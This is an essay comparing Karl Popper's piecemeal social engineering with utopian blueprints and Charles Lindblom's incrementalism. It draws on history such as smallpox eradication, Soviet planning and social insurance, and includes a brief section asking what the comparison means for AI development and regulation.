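# Piecemeal Reform Against Concrete Evils Versus Utopian Blueprints, and What the Choice Means for AI Strategy

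## Two approaches to reform and where they came from

In the early 1940s the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) contrasted two approaches to reforming a society, which he called piecemeal and utopian social engineering. A piecemeal reformer starts from a concrete evil, a present condition from which identifiable people suffer, such as unemployment or disease. The reformer changes one institution to relieve it, watches the results and corrects the mistakes. A utopian reformer first settles on a blueprint of the ideal society, then rebuilds society as a whole to match. In the 1950s the American economist and political scientist Charles Lindblom (1917–2018) studied how governments make policy and arrived at a preference for piecemeal reform close to Popper's. He argued that good policy analysis moves away from ills in small steps, each open to correction by the next.

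The two approaches differ on whether a reformer must know what society should finally look like, or only what is wrong with it now.

Popper put the case for the utopian approach rather well before attacking it in a 1940 lecture, *Ideal and Reality in Society*. (The programmer leontrolski (2022) reprints it in *Karl Popper on rewrites*, partly to warn colleagues who want to tear down software and build a perfect replacement.) The utopian argues that an action is rational only so far as it serves some end, and that partial ends can lead away from the final one. A politician who wants to act rationally must therefore work out the ideal state, at least in outline, before looking for the means to reach it. Popper called this argument convincing and attractive, and thought that made it more dangerous. He replied that people can agree much more easily about what hurts them than about what would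 be perfect, and that they can correct a mistake in one institution.

Popper also warned his audience not to treat the dispute as the familiar one between political idealists and realists. Idealists accuse realists of drifting along the line of least resistance, and Popper did not want to defend that. His piecemeal reformer actively looks for the greatest and most urgent evils.

### Popper in New Zealand

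Popper grew up in Vienna. Munz (1998), in *Popper, Karl Raimund*, describes a restless young man who served an apprenticeship with a cabinetmaker, worked with delinquent adolescents, took a doctorate in philosophy and qualified as a schoolteacher. In his teens he was a socialist and, for a time, a Marxist. In 1934 he published a book on scientific method, in which he argued that a scientific theory must make predictions that evidence could refute, and that scientific knowledge is therefore always provisional. His later politics relies heavily on this argument. He treated a reform as a trial whose purpose was to find errors.

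Popper came from a Jewish family and decided to leave Austria as Nazism advanced there. In 1936 he heard of a lectureship in Christchurch, New Zealand, and he took it up early the next year. According to the UCL Press chapter *The Open Society*, he had kept his criticisms of the German and Austrian socialists to himself for fear of weakening Hitler's opponents. He gave up this restraint when Hitler occupied Austria in March 1938, and began writing what became *The Poverty of Historicism*. Its sections on Plato grew into a second, much longer book, *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, which appeared in 1945. He called the writing his war effort, although *The Open Society* never mentions Hitler or Stalin by name. Its main targets are Plato, Hegel and Marx.

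Popper was a refugee from Hitler, but he chose these three targets because he found historicism in all of them. In his sense, historicism is the belief that history follows laws towards a known end, so social science should predict where society is going. (Historians often use the word for something quite different.) Plato thought cities naturally decay, and Marx thought society naturally moves towards socialism. Popper had seen the effects of this belief in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says he was appalled that Austrian Marxists in effect welcomed the rise of fascism because they took it for a necessary step towards the collapse of capitalism.

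Popper linked historicism with holism, the view that some things, including societies, can be understood only as wholes. He worried most about the practical conclusion that reformers, too, must act on society as a whole.

Historicism and utopian planning are, strictly, incompatible. Someone who believes that laws fix the course of history should find planning pointless, and Marx mocked socialists who drew up designs for the future. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper*, Popper admitted that the alliance between the two was "somewhat strange" and explained it by their shared holism and hope for a final, harmonious state. A reformer can design an ideal society without believing that history is heading there, so refuting historicism does not refute that reformer's position.

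Popper probably did not have Stalin's five-year plans in mind at first, though readers today tend to assume he did. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when he wrote these books he still regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal and thought of totalitarianism as a right-wing problem. In the 1940 lecture he even counted Russia among the places where only piecemeal methods had worked. Munz, however, remembers Popper in Christchurch as a well-known opponent of communism at a time when many people admired the Soviet ally. Both accounts could be true if his views were changing. By 1957 he clearly counted communism among his targets, because he dedicated the book edition of *The Poverty of Historicism* to the victims of fascist and communist belief in historical destiny.

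Some of Popper's opponents were his contemporaries. The economist Otto Neurath and the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who had also fled the Nazis, argued in the same years for planning that considered society as a whole.

### Lindblom at Yale

Lindblom's surroundings were much safer, though not always friendly. According to Woodhouse's encyclopedia entry *Lindblom, Charles Edward*, the head of department at Minnesota, where Lindblom began teaching economics in 1939, rebuked him for giving an undergraduate club a talk on market socialism. Lindblom did not get tenure. He moved in 1946 to Yale, where the economics chair urged him to resign, predicting that he would never become a full professor. He drifted towards political science, helped by a collaboration with the political scientist Robert Dahl. In 1953 the two published *Politics, Economics, and Welfare*, which compared markets, hierarchies,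 bargaining and elected government as ways for a society to make decisions. The idea of incrementalism, or making policy by small changes, first appears there.

He also had some experience of policymaking. A 1960 Yale yearbook profile, which the economist Collier reprints in *Chicago. Meet Ph.D. alumnus, Charles E. Lindblom, 1945*, lists his work for a governor of Connecticut on housing legislation, for a United States Senate subcommittee and for the RAND Corporation. Analysts at RAND, a research institute, were then developing formal methods for choosing among military and public programmes.

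Formal methods of that kind rest on an ideal of comprehensive planning, in which the planner decides what to value, surveys the available policies, and picks the one that best serves those values. In his 1959 article "The Science of 'Muddling Through'", Lindblom called this the root method and contrasted it with a branch method, in which people work out what they value and what to do about it at the same time. He argued that nobody can carry out the root method on a complex problem, however clever the analysts. The University of Utah's course notes on *"Muddling Through"?* compare the two methods.

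Popper feared a ruler with a plan and the power to force it through. Lindblom wrote for officials in a working democracy, where hardly anyone has such power, and the danger he saw was a false picture of what analysis can do. He also criticized the status quo. Woodhouse quotes him concluding in 1977 that the large private corporation does not fit into democratic theory at all, and telling fellow political scientists a few years later that their discipline needed more radical thought.

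### Four things the debate runs together

An encyclopedia entry on *piecemeal social engineering* describes Popper's method as small-scale, incremental and continuously amended in the light of experience. Most summaries add that it aims at concrete problems and leaves ideals alone. That makes four properties, and people who argue about piecemeal reform often slide from one to another without noticing. They answer four separate questions:

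1. How big is the step? That is, how far does a single measure move things from where they stand?
2. How much of society does it touch: one institution, several linked ones, or all of them?
3. What sets the direction, an evil to get away from or an ideal to approach?
4. How do people revise it? Does anyone check the results, and can they still change course?

Size and scope are the easiest pair to confuse. A one-point rise in sales tax is a small change that affects nearly everyone, while abolishing a country's only military academy is a large change to one institution.

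The campaign against smallpox shows that a very large reform can still target a single evil and remain open to correction. In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified programme to eradicate the disease worldwide, when it was killing about two million people a year, and in 1980 it declared that it had succeeded. Nobody needed a picture of the good society to pursue this goal, and the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the work despite disagreeing about what a good society was. The campaigners also revised their methods as they went. They had relied on vaccinating whole populations, but experience in West Africa showed that they could stop outbreaks by finding cases quickly and vaccinating the people around them, so they put more and more of their effort there.

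Fabian socialism, by contrast, pursued a sweeping goal by gradual means. A group of London intellectuals founded the Fabian Society in 1884 and named it after Fabius, the Roman general who wore Hannibal down by avoiding pitched battles. The Fabians worked through town councils and Parliament for modest measures, such as municipal gas and water and a legal minimum wage, but their ultimate aim was the common ownership of land and industry. In 1920 two leading members, Sidney and Beatrice Webb, published a full constitution for a socialist Britain. Three years later Sidney Webb assured the Labour Party of "the inevitability of gradualness", a distinctly historicist phrase.

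No one could have told what kind of reform a town council was pursuing from its purchase of a gasworks alone. Joseph Chamberlain, who was not a socialist, had Birmingham buy out its gas companies in the 1870s. A Fabian councillor would have voted with him, for partly different reasons.

Popper linked the four properties less closely than his summarisers do. In the lecture that leontrolski reprints, he said that the piecemeal politician "may or may not have a blueprint of society before his mind". According to *Popper 1944*, a set of student notes hosted on Knowt, he also allowed that piecemeal reform might extend as far as a constitution, and he placed the real difference between the two approaches in caution and readiness for surprises. If the notes are right, he considered revision more important than size.

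Many of Lindblom's readers were similarly confused. Woodhouse reports that they reduced his theory to "small steps", and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky mocked the resulting search for the magic size of an increment. Critics took the theory to be conservative. Lindblom replied in 1979 that a quick succession of small changes can transform the status quo sooner than a rare big change can. That reply does not apply to every project. The political scientist Paul Schulman had pointed out in 1975 that some undertakings, including the American moon programme, have to be done completely to work at all.

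In *The Open Society as an Enemy*, Alexander (2024) objects that Popper offers only a choice between tackling one problem and reconstructing the entire social world. A reformer might instead tackle a few problems together because a remedy for one makes another better or worse, an approach Alexander calls multifaceted social engineering. This correction seems fair, and it makes the scope of reform a matter of degree.

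Cornelissen (2014) argues in *Politics between philosophy and polemics* that Popper cannot easily keep piecemeal and utopian engineering apart so long as he models political reason on engineering. An engineer can work out the means to an end, but the choice of end has to come from somewhere else, whether the end is to remove a list of evils or to reach an ideal. I think many readers would agree with Cornelissen about where the list of evils comes from. But the two approaches still differ in revision, because a piecemeal reformer checks results and changes course instead of keeping to a fixed plan.

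The four are still related in practice. Large steps are usually harder to reverse, and when a reform changes many institutions at once, it is harder to tell which change caused which result. But these connections are empirical and can fail in a given case. In 1979, the political theorists Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner already doubted that small changes are always safer and more reversible.

### Why AI raises the question again

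Several artificial intelligence (AI) companies have announced what kind of AI they want to build. OpenAI has named artificial general intelligence (AGI) as its goal since its early years, and in 2025 Meta named its main AI division Superintelligence Labs. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in all or nearly all fields. Definitions vary by company, and OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

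Legislators, by contrast, have mostly started from harms that somebody could point to or readily foresee. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts uses of AI by risk and bans some, such as social scoring, though it also puts some duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. An American federal law of 2025 requires online platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including images made with AI.

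A goal for a technology specifies much less than a blueprint for society. A company can aim at superintelligence and have very little to say about who should govern, own or work once it exists. But the four questions are hard to answer for a technology like this. A developer may regard a new model as a modest improvement on the last one, and within weeks schools, hospitals and software firms are all using it, so a reformer can no longer simply choose to alter one institution at a time. People disagree about whether they could still change course after building a superintelligence. If they could not, correcting mistakes afterwards, which both Popper and Lindblom relied on, would fail at the step where a mistake does the most harm.

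## Popper's case for fighting concrete evils

In *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 address in Brussels, Popper agreed with the utopian that nobody can judge whether an action is rational without knowing its aim. He rejected the next step, that political action must aim at a final state of society. A law that builds hospitals has an aim, and people can judge it by whether the sick get better care. The utopian would call this a partial aim, worth pursuing only if it brings the ideal state closer. Popper answered that anyone who cares about human misery at all has to count the misery a measure causes or relieves now, along with whatever it contributes to a distant future.

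Popper argued that we can't justify a generation's suffering by calling the present a stage on the way to a better future, because every generation is passing. The same reasoning would justify the next generation's suffering, and the happy generation for whose sake they suffered would be passing too. He held that all generations have an equal right to consideration, but that our immediate duties are to the present generation and the next. He did not explain how to get from the first claim to the second.

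The argument so far is about what people owe one another, but most of Popper's case is about method. He tries to show that utopians fail by their own standard of rational action.

### What planners would need to know

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper (1945) argued that factual knowledge comes from experience, and that nobody has enough experience of rebuilding societies to do it rationally. Few people, if any, could judge from a blueprint whether a whole society would work, or how much suffering building it would cause.

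Popper expected any attempt to rebuild society from scratch to contain many mistakes. The planners could then correct them through a long series of small adjustments, which is piecemeal engineering, or demolish everything and start again, which would produce more mistakes. If they end up making small adjustments anyway, he thought, they might have adjusted the old society without demolishing it. This argument holds only if small adjustments to the old society could have produced one as good as the rebuilt one.

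In *The Poverty of Historicism* Popper argued that the larger a social change is, the more unexpected consequences it has and the more its planners have to improvise. He called this "unplanned planning", as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Many of the surprises arise because people do not behave as the design requires. The planners, who had promised a society fit for men and women to live in, then feel driven to mould people to fit it. This would also spoil the evidence about whether the plan works, since the planners could blame any discontent on people they had not finished moulding.

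Utopians can reasonably reply that if reformers lack experience of large changes, they should make some and learn from them, because we can learn little about socialism in a country by trying it in one factory or village. Popper agreed that an isolated village is a poor test, because it remakes the whole of a tiny society, whereas reformers want to know how a change works under ordinary conditions. But they can learn that by changing one institution within ordinary society, as governments do when they introduce a new tax or penal reform. Popper even counted opening a shop and reserving a theatre ticket as social experiments, which is a very broad use of the term.

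Popper argued that large-scale planning works only after piecemeal trials, and only within the range of experience that those trials covered. He applied this even to engineers, who plan complicated machines as a whole, and sometimes the factory to build them in as well. They can do this because they, or their predecessors, have already made the mistakes. A manufacturer who wants a new engine builds a model first and adjusts it part by part before anyone draws up the final plans.

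This answer implies that reformers may in time attempt larger things, since large plans become reasonable once enough trials have accumulated. Popper accepted this in a note to the same chapter, where he wrote that piecemeal engineering can be bold and need not keep to small problems. How much complication reformers can handle depends on how much experience they have. One of his examples of a blueprint for a single institution was budgeting against depressions, which affects nearly everyone in a country.

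Popper wrote that we cannot possess the knowledge needed to plan a whole society, since we have too little experience of such planning. This looks too strong. In *We can work it out*, a chapter of *The Open Society as an Enemy*, Alexander (2024) objects that "we cannot know" does not follow from "we have not tried". Someone who has never baked bread does not know how to, but could learn. In his next sentence, Popper said that the knowledge does not exist "at present", which better fits the weaker claim that we do not have it yet.

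On the weaker claim, utopian engineering is only very hard. Alexander lists three conditions for its success:

- a leader benevolent and skilful enough to win the sacrifices it needs
- successors who share those qualities and keep to the plan
- enough knowledge of what society wants and needs, now and later

Every large project inconveniences somebody, so every society has to worry about leaders and successors. Popper's case therefore has to rest mainly on his argument about knowledge.

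Alexander still thinks Popper was right about knowledge, but for a reason Popper did not give, which is that people have since repeatedly tried and failed to gain the missing experience. The biggest attempt was Soviet central planning, and Alexander takes some examples from *Pandora's Box*, a 1992 BBC documentary series. If the plan called for 1,000 coffins in an area where only 800 people died, the workers still made all 1,000. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, complained that sofas kept getting bigger and that chandeliers were becoming so heavy they might tear out of the ceiling. This happened because planners measured success by the amount of raw material used, and the easiest way to use more was to make everything bigger.

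The Soviet record is good evidence against plans of that kind. It is weaker evidence against plans such as redesigning a constitution and a system of property, which take far less detailed knowledge than setting the output of every workshop. Alexander also blames part of the failure on the leaders' paranoia, which is separate from what planners could have known. But utopians can no longer say that nobody has tried, and they now have to explain why the next attempt would go better.

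### One change at a time

Popper held that reformers should alter one institution at a time, mainly so that they can tell what each change does. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, he writes that the piecemeal engineer avoids any reform so complex that he could no longer "disentangle causes and effects" (quoted in Econlib's 2024 article *Fine Tuning Policy*).

Suppose a government changes the tax system, the schools and employment law in the same year, and unemployment then falls by two points. The government can't tell from that one figure how much each reform contributed or how the reforms affected each other. The tax reform might have lowered unemployment by three points while the new employment law raised it by one. Or the tax and employment reforms might have lowered it by one point each, while the school reform had no effect yet. If the government had changed only employment law, it would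 have had far fewer explanations to consider.

Unemployment insurance was on Popper's list of single institutions, and its early history in Britain fits his method well. It addresses an easily stated evil, a family left with no income when a worker loses a job. The blueprint has to settle who pays in, who may claim, how much they get and for how long. In 1911 Parliament settled these questions cautiously, with a compulsory scheme for about two and a quarter million workers in trades such as building and shipbuilding, where work was irregular. The scheme paid seven shillings a week for at most fifteen weeks in a year.

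Officials can check a scheme like this for specific failures. The fund may run short, families may still become destitute when the fifteen weeks are up, or claimants may take longer to look for work. Each problem can be addressed without changing the rest of society, for example by raising contributions, extending benefits or tightening conditions. If the whole scheme had failed, Parliament could have repealed it, at some cost to the workers who had paid in. Parliament judged it a success, and in 1920 extended the insurance to about eleven million people.

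A severe slump began within months, and in 1921 unemployment passed two million. The fund went into debt, and governments spent the next decade changing the rules. Although Parliament had changed only one institution, economists still disagreed about the effects almost sixty years later. In 1979 Daniel Benjamin and Levis Kochin argued that benefits explained much of Britain's unemployment between the wars by making it easier to stay out of work, but other economists disputed their findings.

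Changing one institution at a time prevents other reforms from confusing the results, but changes in the economy can still affect them. A reformer who wants a clearer answer also needs a comparison, such as districts where the scheme starts later.

Econlib doubts that social reformers can learn from experience in the way engineers do. It describes American health care as the product of piecemeal reform. Congress or the states passed a remedy for one problem, the remedy caused new problems, and they passed further remedies for those. The economists Liran Einav and Amy Finkelstein, whose book *We've Got You Covered* tells this history, want to rebuild the system from scratch. Econlib explains the poor result using the writer David Epstein's distinction between "kind" and "wicked" learning environments. In a kind environment, feedback is quick and accurate, and next year resembles this year.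 In a wicked one, feedback may be late, misleading or absent, and the rules may change. Econlib considers health policy wicked, whereas car design is kind despite being complicated. Health policymakers may also have little incentive to act on what they learn.

Wicked conditions are at least as bad for anyone who rebuilds the whole system at once as they are for piecemeal reformers, and Econlib is unconvinced by Einav and Finkelstein's proposals too. A defender of Popper can add that he wanted reformers to test each remedy and correct it if it failed, not just add another layer. But legislatures often do just add another layer, so the objection is a serious one against piecemeal reform as governments usually practise it.

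### Complaints, power and changing minds

When unemployment insurance fails, claimants complain. Popper thought that a government rebuilding a whole society would lose these complaints as a source of information, even if its rulers meant well.

In the 1940 lecture that leontrolski reprints, Popper argued that rebuilding a society inconveniences a great many people for a long time. To carry it through despite their opposition, a few people need strong central power. These rulers must override unreasonable objections, since some people will object to anything. But they will suppress reasonable objections too, and people who fear them will keep quiet. Even a kind dictator therefore has trouble finding out whether his measures do what he intended. In the book, Popper credited the French historian and politician Alexis de Tocqueville with seeing this difficulty a century earlier.

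Popper said only that such a project is likely to lead to dictatorship, and some broad programmes have not. The Labour government that Britain elected in 1945 nationalised coal, the railways and the Bank of England and founded the National Health Service within about three years. It did so under a free press and a parliamentary opposition, and it left office after losing the 1951 election. Its reforms were extensive but fell well short of creating a new society. Popper's argument is strongest against plans that would fail if their supporters lost an election.

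Popper gave a second reason to expect force. People can learn from science how to build a plough or an atomic bomb, but not which to build, or which of two pictures of the ideal society to choose. Popper thought argument could still help people decide about ends, though he did not expect it to settle every disagreement about an ideal. If everything depends on fixing one ideal, its supporters have to win over their rivals or crush them, as in a war of religion.

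The planners also have to keep the ideal fixed for a long time. Alexander compares the task to building the Elizabeth Line, a London railway only 42 kilometres long. The ideas behind it date from 1919, Parliament approved it in 2008, and it opened in 2022. Rebuilding a society would take generations, and by then people may want something else. The steps already taken may lead away from the new ideal, and if the next generation also changes its mind, the society may keep changing direction without reaching any ideal. The planners can prevent this only by stopping people from changing their minds, which requires propaganda and more suppression.

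Changing ideals also affect piecemeal reform, but they do less damage. If a later government abolishes unemployment insurance, the families who already received payments will still have been helped.

Popper accepted that a good end can sometimes justify a harmful means. In a note to chapter 9, he observed that the means comes first and is usually more certain than the end. A surgeon who cuts off a limb to save a life has good grounds for expecting to succeed, much better than those of someone who starts a civil war to bring lasting peace. Some Marxists held that a violent revolution would cause less suffering than leaving capitalism in place. Popper asked how anyone could measure the two, and whether one generation may be condemned to suffer for later ones. So a fairly concrete and reachable end may justify temporary hardships that a distant ideal could not.

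### Suffering before happiness

The arguments so far apply to any sweeping plan, whatever its aim, but Popper also had a moral reason to start from evils. He wanted to replace the utilitarian goal of the greatest happiness of the greatest number with the least avoidable suffering for all. He added that people should share unavoidable suffering, such as hunger in a shortage, as equally as possible.

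Popper argued that a person in pain makes a direct appeal for help, while a person who is already doing well makes no similar appeal to be made happier. He also held that one person's pleasure cannot make up for another's pain. He thought negative aims were clearer, and compared them to the way scientists make progress by eliminating false theories. He also believed that people agree more easily on evils than on ideals.

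Popper still considered happiness important. Cornelissen quotes an unpublished paper from the mid-1940s, "Public and Private Values", in which Popper distinguished what is important from what is urgent. Few things matter more in life than hopes and dreams, he wrote, but the most urgent duty is to fight the greatest and most concrete evil. He wanted governments to deal with what is urgent and leave people to pursue happiness for themselves.

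In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. (Ninian) Smart gave the view that relieving suffering takes priority over promoting happiness its usual name and its best-known objection. Traditional utilitarianism chooses the act that yields the most happiness after subtracting suffering, while strict negative utilitarianism ignores happiness and chooses the act that leads to the least suffering. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Using it would end human suffering, whereas doing nothing would allow at least some more before everyone now alive has died. On the strict theory, the ruler therefore has a duty to use the weapon, however happy most people are.

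Smart thought this would plainly be wicked. By the same reasoning, painless murder would benefit the victim, and he suggested drily that the state might license it.

Smart admitted that the example did not quite work against Popper, who had paired this principle with two others, tolerance of the tolerant and opposition to tyranny. A ruler who blows up the world may well count as a tyrant. Smart replied that these principles have no independent standing. He argued that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and nobody would be left to suffer after the explosion. That may be true of Smart's own ethics, but it is doubtful as an account of Popper's. As Cornelissen notes, the Popper scholar Jeremy Shearmur finds a Kantian strand in Popper's thought alongside the concern with suffering, according to which people are ends in themselves and may not be sacrificed to the general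 well-being. Shearmur sees a tension between the two strands, but a person who holds both has a reason not to use the weapon.

Ninian's brother J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian philosopher, took this line of thought further in *Negative utilitarianism* (1989), which treats the relief of suffering as a rule of thumb for public policy. Misery is often the most pressing problem a government can do something about, and a traditional utilitarian can say so without ignoring happiness. Smart thinks a charitable reader should not take Popper to be a strict negative utilitarian.

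One can also keep the strict theory and argue that its rivals do no better. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, points out that traditional utilitarianism would also approve of killing everyone in some cases. Suppose that if humanity continues, P will be 100 and N will be 40. Someone could instead kill everyone painlessly and replace them with a larger population for whom P is 300 and N is 100. If these are the only two options, traditional utilitarianism favours the killing, because P minus N would be 200 instead of 60. Negative utilitarianism forbids it, because suffering (N) would rise from 40 to 100. Knutsson concludes that such examples give no reason to prefer the traditional theory.

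That is a fair point against a traditional utilitarian, but it won't persuade a reader who thinks killing everyone is wrong whatever a theory implies, and who will probably reject both theories. But piecemeal reform does not need the strict theory. Unemployment insurance makes sense to anyone who thinks a government should usually help the destitute before trying to make comfortable people happier.

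### Ideals, ambition and the Soviet case

In 1945 Popper still allowed a piecemeal reformer to have a blueprint in mind, but by 1947 he sounded stricter. He told his audience not to work for a distant ideal, however inspiring, and to attack misery by direct means, such as a minimum income for everybody. The two statements are consistent if an ideal may suggest where to look for evils but may not by itself justify a measure. One could then ask whether a proposal would still be worth carrying out if the rest of the plan never happened. Unemployment insurance easily passes this test, while clearing a town to make room for the first district of an ideal city fails it.

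Some very ambitious projects also pass Popper's test. He wanted international courts and an international police force to suppress wars of aggression, and wrote that setting them up was "not even a very difficult problem", which now looks optimistic. But he warned against promising to abolish war for good. He argued that the League of Nations failed to act when Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 largely because people felt that the League existed to end all wars, not to wage them.

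The Soviet Union was a much harder case for Popper. In 1940 he counted it among the successes of piecemeal methods, and he had some grounds for doing so. Marx had left the Bolsheviks no design for a socialist society, so they took power in 1917 without an economic blueprint. They tried war communism, with state control of industry and forced requisitions of grain, and when it had failed badly, Lenin let private trade return in 1921. That looks like trial and error. Yet Popper also wrote that Marx shared Plato's dream of a revolution that would transform the whole social world. Popper had treated blueprints and sweeping change as going together, but the early Soviet government attempted sweeping change without a blueprint, which made it piecemeal by one test and utopian by the other.

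The changes Stalin's government made at the end of the 1920s were both planned and sweeping. It set five-year targets and forced peasants to merge their farms into collectives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that collectivization killed some ten million people, and that the government also tried to produce a new kind of person, the "New Soviet Man". All this had happened before Popper gave his lecture. The encyclopedia attributes his mild view partly to his belief that the revolution had been progressive, and partly to the Soviet Union's role as an ally against fascism in the war. It adds that the wider world did not yet know the full horrors.

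Alexander now uses the same country, the Soviet Union, as the main evidence against utopian reform. Popper's mistake suggests that outsiders may find it hard to tell piecemeal reform from utopian reform while it is under way, particularly if they judge it by its leaders' stated aims. In 1940 it would have been more useful to ask whether a Soviet farmer could safely report that a collective farm was failing.

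## Lindblom's case for moving away from ills step by step

The officials Lindblom had in mind heard plenty of complaints, unlike the planners Popper feared, but he thought they could not plan comprehensively either. In *The science of "muddling" through*, Lindblom (1959) asked readers to imagine an administrator in charge of inflation policy.

Under the root method, the administrator starts by listing every value that inflation policy affects, such as full employment, business profits, the safety of small savings and the avoidance of a stock market crash. The administrator ranks these values and decides how much of one is worth giving up to gain a given amount of another. The administrator then lists all possible policies, from abolishing prices and markets to abolishing every public control, uses economic theory to predict what each would do, and picks the one that yields the most value.

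Under the branch method, the administrator tries to keep prices level, perhaps with an eye on employment, and would admit if asked to ignoring nearly everything else. The administrator considers a few policies, most of them familiar from past arguments, and predicts their effects by looking at what happened when governments took similar small steps before. One policy may hold prices steadier at some risk to jobs, and another may protect jobs but let prices rise a little. By choosing between them, the administrator also decides how much unemployment to accept for steadier prices. The administrator expects the policy to work only partly and expects to face the same problem again before long.

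Lindblom did not invent the root method as an easy target, since the political scientist Edward Banfield (1959) defined a rational decision in much the same way in *Ends and Means in Planning*. Banfield then asked why organisations do so little planning of that kind.

### Why nobody can finish a complete analysis

Suppose the administrator has ten policy instruments, among them interest rates, several taxes and wage controls, and considers only five settings for each. That makes 5^10, or about 9.8 million, possible policies. Comparing them at one minute each, without sleep, would take more than 18 years. A computer can list the combinations almost at once, but someone still has to predict the effects of each and decide what those effects are worth.

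Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, used the United States federal budget as his example. The budget was about $70 billion, and the document ran to 2,000 pages, with many thousands more pages of committee hearings. He wrote that dividing the work among committees helps, but that somebody has to coordinate them and each develops its own aims. He suspected that trying even harder to be comprehensive could make decisions worse, and he thought tossing a coin would be more rational for some problems.

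More information would not remove the difficulty about values. Few people can say in the abstract how much inflation they would accept for a given fall in unemployment, but they can usually choose between two actual proposals. Lindblom compared them to a car buyer, who does not rank speed, status and beauty before looking at cars, and may not think about beauty at all until there are cars to compare. Legislators who want a sales tax for different reasons can also agree on it without first agreeing on their aims.

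Lindblom can therefore answer Cornelissen's question of where a reformer's ends come from by saying that people work them out as they choose between policies. But a government that accepts an extra point of unemployment in March to bring inflation down may refuse the same bargain in October, and without a ranking of values it is hard to say which choice was the mistake. Lindblom expected people to learn about their values from experience, so he might say that the government had learned something in between, though sometimes it will just have been inconsistent.

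Twenty years later, in "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through" (1979), Lindblom argued that every analysis of a complex problem is incomplete, so analysts can only choose whether to leave things out by accident or by design. An analyst who has six weeks and tries to cover everything will run out of time and omit whatever happened to come last on the list, while one who accepts the limit from the start can at least decide what to omit.

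The economist John Kay recalls that Igor Ansoff, who reprinted the 1959 article in a collection on business strategy, thought the root method's complete analysis was possible. But a company that mostly wants profit can rank its goals much more easily than a government can.

A bigger problem is that the argument for deliberately incomplete analysis does not by itself favour small steps. An analyst could follow it by ignoring every minor adjustment and comparing three radical reforms.

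### What Lindblom meant by incremental analysis

In 1979 Lindblom distinguished several things that people had been calling incrementalism. Incremental politics is a pattern of change in which policy moves by small steps, while incremental analysis is a way of thinking about policy. A government can have either without the other. It can take a small step after broad analysis, as when a commission studies the whole tax system for three years and then recommends a one-point rise. It can also take a large step after narrow analysis, as when a president goes to war after spending an afternoon on two options.

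He distinguished three kinds of incremental analysis, each broader than the one before:

- **Simple incremental analysis** considers only policies that differ slightly from the present one.
- **Disjointed incrementalism** combines that limit with several other shortcuts that support it.
- **Strategic analysis** is any thoughtfully chosen set of shortcuts for a problem too complex to analyse completely.

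The case for designed incompleteness is really a case for strategic analysis. Disjointed incrementalism is one version of it, and Lindblom needed further arguments to show that it is a good one. His 1979 list gives it six stratagems:

1. Analysts look at only a few, fairly familiar policies.
2. They consider values and facts together instead of settling the values first.
3. They pay more attention to ills that need a remedy than to positive goals.
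4. They proceed by trial, error and revised trial.
5. They explore only some of the important consequences of each policy.
6. Many participants, most of them partisans of some interest, share the analytical work.

Lindblom defended ignoring important consequences of a policy on the grounds that other people, inside and outside government, can deal with what the planners neglect. In the 1961 paper he described a president who plans a large highway programme for defence, economic development and less congestion. The planners ignore its effects on toll roads, road deaths, people's homes and church attendance. The toll-road authorities take their case to Congress. Years later, churchmen notice that too many people are out driving on Sundays and look for ways to win them back, perhaps without ever connecting the problem with the highways.

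This works better for toll-road authorities than for people who have no organisation to speak for them. It also works only if a late complaint can still help. The churchmen could still do something about Sunday driving, but a family whose house was demolished for the road could not get it back.

### Remedies in series

The philosopher David Braybrooke helped Lindblom develop the method at book length in *A Strategy of Decision* (1963), which lists eight features of it. Two of these are especially close to Popper's ideas.

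In a remedial orientation, people choose a policy by the ills it moves away from rather than the ideal it moves towards. They may know that too many old people are destitute without having a settled view of how a society should provide for old age. In serial policy-making, people keep returning to the same problem to correct their last attempt, and they do not expect to solve it for good.

The two features support each other, because people who expect to return to a problem can start with fairly rough aims. Lindblom had already listed the benefits of returning in his 1959 article: earlier steps give people evidence about similar ones, each new step tests the last prediction, and people can often undo an error quickly.

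American social insurance grew roughly this way. In 1935 Congress created old-age pensions for workers in commerce and industry. It added benefits for widows and children in 1939, brought in many self-employed and domestic workers in 1950, insured disabled workers in 1956, and created Medicare, the health insurance program for people over 65, in 1965. Each later law covered people or needs that the earlier laws had left out.

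Popper wanted one change at a time, so he might have found the 1950 law untidy, since it raised benefits and widened coverage together. Lindblom was less strict, and mainly wanted people to notice what was still wrong and try again.

Braybrooke and Lindblom did not recommend their method for everything. They sorted decisions by the size of the change and by how well the people deciding understand it:

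| | Small change | Large change |
|---|---|---|
| **Good understanding** | Some technical and administrative decisions, for which synoptic analysis can work | Utopian and revolutionary planning, for which nobody has the necessary understanding |
| **Poor understanding** | Most political decisions, for which they recommended disjointed incrementalism | Wars, revolutions, crises and grand opportunities, for which they knew no established method |

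An opponent can therefore accept most of the book and still say that a crisis or a grand opportunity needs a different approach. The authors would reply that comprehensive analysis is no more likely to work in those cases, since it requires even more understanding.

### How fast small steps can go

In 1979, Lindblom answered the charge of conservatism by arguing that the speed of change is the size of each step multiplied by how often steps are taken.

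Suppose that 20 per cent of poor families get help with childcare. A comprehensive bill would add 30 percentage points, but it provokes such a fight that Congress passes a bill like it only once in fifteen years. Small bills add only 3 points each, but Congress passes one every year. After fifteen years, the comprehensive approach has raised the share to 50 per cent and the small bills have raised it to 65 per cent. Lindblom thought small bills would usually achieve more in practice too, because they do not stir up the antagonisms that delay large ones.

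The multiplication is correct, but the result depends heavily on how often small bills pass. If one passes only every other year, the pace falls to 1.5 points a year and the comprehensive bill is faster. The steps also have to go in the same direction. If Congress acts every year but five of its fifteen acts are cuts of 3 points, the net gain is only 15 points, or 1 point a year.

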